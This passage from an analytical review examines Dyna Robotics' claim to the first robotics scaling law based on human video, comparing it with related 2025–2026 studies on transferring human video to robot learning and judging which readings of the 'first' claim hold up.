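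The likely reason is variety, since most of the robot data came from a limited set of laboratories, while the people in the videos were in homes, workshops and kitchens. An hour of human video also contains more action. The 100-hour human set had about 45,000 separate movement sequences, compared with about 8,000 in the robot set. The comparison favoured human video to some extent, because the researchers selected those 5,000 hours for their diversity. A robot collection chosen with equal care might have done better.

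The abstract overstates the result. It says that, with equal amounts of data, human video gave a 24% lower loss than robot data and success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher on a physical robot. In the body of the paper, those figures come from comparisons with a model that had no robotics pre-training. That model succeeded 40% of the time with familiar objects and never with new ones, while the model pre-trained on human video succeeded 92.5% and 90% of the time. These gains are impressive, but the researchers report no physical test of the model pre-trained on robot data.

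The curve also shows that returns diminish quickly. On unfamiliar tasks, the first 100 hours of human video lowered the loss by about 13% compared with no robotics pre-training, and the next 4,900 hours lowered it by about another 13%.

*HumanScale* had a formula linking hours of human video to a model's errors on robot tasks two months before Dyna announced "the first human-to-robot scaling law for robotics". Unlike Dyna's, its models had already trained on robot data when the researchers tested them. *HumanScale* measured the training loss on held-out robot recordings, which Allshire and colleagues found to be a less reliable guide to a robot's success than action error.

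### Does transfer need robot data first?

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch et al., December 2025), by researchers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, found that human video helped a robot only if the model had already trained on recordings of robots in enough different scenes and tasks. This seems to conflict with Dyna's result.

Physical Intelligence started with versions of the model π0.5 that had trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety in the company's robot data. A sixth version also used data from other types of robot. The company fine-tuned each version twice, once on robot data alone and once with human video added. The human video, about 14 hours long, showed something missing from the robot data, such as a new kitchen or a rule for sorting eggs by colour. The company treated the people in it as one more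 type of robot and used no special method to match hands to grippers.

Human video brought no benefit to the versions with 0% or 25% of the variety and clear benefits to those with 75% or more. With the full π0.5 model, it had these effects:

| Test | Robot data only | Human video added |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
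| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Versions of the model with little pre-training represented human and robot recordings quite differently. As the variety of pre-training increased, the two sets of representations came to overlap, which may be why the model could apply what it learned from one kind of recording to the other.

DYNA-2 doesn't contradict these results. The two experiments used human video at different stages of training and in very different amounts, and a model can fail to learn from 14 hours of video and still learn from 1,000. Kareer and colleagues added a few hours at the end and varied the robot data used before that. Dyna started with at least 1,000 hours of human video, before any robot data, and added no more later.

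If the 2025 study is taken to show that transfer from human video requires robot pre-training, then *EgoScale*, *HumanScale* and DYNA-2 are all evidence against that claim. The narrower conclusion that a small amount of human video helps only a model with broad experience still holds, though that experience might come from people instead of robots.

A later experiment supports this possibility. In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20 robot demonstrations and 500 human demonstrations of folding cloth, and the robot could not do the task usefully. When they used the same demonstrations with a model that had first trained on a large, varied collection of human video, the robot succeeded 80% of the time in familiar conditions, 80% with new cloths and 60% in new scenes. But that earlier training also included about 90 hours of robot data, including some towel folding,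 so the human video may not account for all of the improvement.

Dyna could test the idea more cleanly by adding the same few hours of human video of a new task to the post-training of each of its four existing models. If this helped only the models pretrained on more human video, broad human experience would be making the new video useful, as broad robot experience did for π0.5.

### Larger collections

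*DreamDojo* (2026) trained a model on 44,000 hours of egocentric video, more than twice as much as *EgoScale* used. Like 1X's model, the model simulates the results of a robot's movements. Most of the video had no action labels, so the network learned a compact description of the change between frames, called a latent action, to use in their place. After a little training on a particular robot's data, the model could simulate that robot at nearly 11 frames per second. *DreamDojo* is a precedent for large-scale learning from human video, but not for a law relating hours of video to robot performance.

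JD's JoyAI-RA 0.5 is closer to DYNA-2. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that the model's score on a physical robot kept rising as human video increased from roughly 5,300 to 53,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The newsletter reasonably regards agreement between two companies as stronger evidence than either result alone. But JD's model also trained on more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations, so the result is about human video as a supplement to robot data.

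The same JD laboratory published *ZimaBlue* (2026) in September. This world-action model learns from video without action labels, then from many types of robot, and finally from the robot it will control. The developers tested it on tasks not in the training data.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 hours from the target robot | 36.1% |
| With other robots' data added, 6,000 hours | 46.1% |
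| With 60,000 hours of video added | 66.9% |
| With 120,000 hours of video added | 77.8% |

Ten points of the rise from 36.1% to 77.8% came from other robots' data, before the developers added any of the video, although the abstract attributes the whole rise to scaling up to 120,000 hours of video. The other 31.7 points are a large gain, and the second 60,000 hours of video cut the failure rate by a third. That is encouraging for Dyna, whose robots improved much less between 100,000 and a million hours. But the video in *ZimaBlue* includes recordings of robots as well as people, and three amounts of video (none, 60,000 and 120,000 hours) are too few to show much about the shape of the curve.

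### A public test of the trend

The closest public counterpart to Dyna's experiment is *Open-HumanWAM*, which appeared in November 2026 and came from Juncheng Ma's group, which had also produced *HumanScale*. The group pre-trained world-action models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video. In one series of tests, the action network received the current image but not the predicted future video, as in DYNA-2. The group post-trained each model on 50 simulated tasks and measured its success rate.

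In scenes like those in the post-training data, the success rate rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of video to 80.0% with 10,000 hours. With new backgrounds and table surfaces, it rose from 25.2% to 58.1%, about 16 points for each tenfold increase in video. Human video therefore helped the robot much more in unfamiliar surroundings than in familiar ones. A company whose robots do the same job in the same room might gain fairly little from it.

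Luck affects these results much less than it affects Dyna's robot scores, because each model made 2,500 attempts in each type of scene. But the group used larger batches of examples for the larger datasets, so the models trained on more video also received more computation. It also reported the best saved version of each model for each type of scene, which somewhat inflates every score.

A second series, in which the action network could also use predicted video, extended to 50,000 hours. It covers much of the range where Dyna found its bend but shows no comparable jump. With new backgrounds, success rose about 8 points per tenfold increase in video up to 5,000 hours, and 11 points between 5,000 and 50,000. This makes it more likely that Dyna's bend came from a 10,000-hour model that happened to perform poorly or from something specific to Dyna's tests, although simulated success rates and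 action errors don't necessarily change together.

*Open-HumanWAM* also tested how much the action labels contribute. With 1,000 hours of video and no labels, the model succeeded 13.0% of the time with new backgrounds. Adding labels for about half of the same video raised success to 34.8%. *ZimaBlue* suggests that unlabelled video can be very useful, but its model later trained on thousands of hours of labelled robot data. Dyna had labels for at least a quarter of its million hours. A company that buys video but has neither hand tracking nor a large robot dataset could be disappointed.

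Dyna's curve would also look different if the variety in its footage had grown differently. Ma's group saw steeper gains when variety grew along with the hours, but its two series of models ended with the same 5,000-hour dataset. One started with 100 hours covering 62 tasks and the other with 100 hours covering 2,288. The first series could improve more steeply because its narrower dataset gave it a worse start. So if Dyna's 1,000 hours came from relatively few places, its curve would be steeper than if they came from many, even with an identical million-hour model.

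Sun and colleagues found that a wider variety of tasks can even worsen results. They compared adding hours to the same 500 tasks with expanding to as many as 6,000 tasks. At 2,000 and 4,000 hours, keeping to the 500 tasks gave better results on several measures, and scores for precise work fell as rarer tasks were added. Citing both *EgoScale* and DYNA-2, they caution that a single curve of performance against total hours doesn't show which properties of the video produced the improvement.

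*EgoStudy* found only a small gain on robots from more human video. When Yuan and colleagues increased the video a hundredfold, their world-action model's success rate in simulation rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 attempts for each version, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Their vision-language-action model improved by a similar amount, which makes a real but small benefit more plausible. All their models trained on robot data from the start, so the human video had less to add.

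### Which "first" survives

Dyna Robotics used the word "first" for several things in its press release, and they don't all have the same precedent.

| Reading of the claim | Closest earlier result | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| First scaling law in robotics | Lin and colleagues, 2024 | No |
| First scaling law with pre-training on human video alone | *EgoScale*, February 2026 | No |
| First law linking human video to errors on robot tasks | *HumanScale*, June 2026, after post-training | Only for errors measured before any robot training |
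| First robot model trained on more than a million hours | GEN-1, April 2026, with about half a million hours | Yes |

The headline claim, the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data", is false on its most natural reading, because *EgoScale* had already given a formula, pre-trained on human video alone and found that robots improved as the hours of video increased. Dyna doesn't explain what makes a law "true". DYNA-2 has the better claim if the law must hold over a wide range, since its video increased a thousandfold, but *EgoScale* has the better claim if the points must lie close to the line.

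The word "entirely" narrows the claim further. Every physical robot in both studies needed robot data before its test, so only the action errors measure what models learned entirely from human video. Dyna was the first of these groups to test models trained only on human video against recordings of robots, and to show that the errors fell as the amount of video increased. That is a real advance, but four points with a bend in the middle are weak evidence for a law.

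The claim about size is the easiest to defend. HumanNet, a public collection, already contained a million hours of video of people at work, more than 800,000 of them egocentric. But *HumanScale* trained on only 5,000 of those hours, and *Open-HumanWAM* later used about 41,000. Dyna was the first to train a robot model on a collection the size of HumanNet and report the results.
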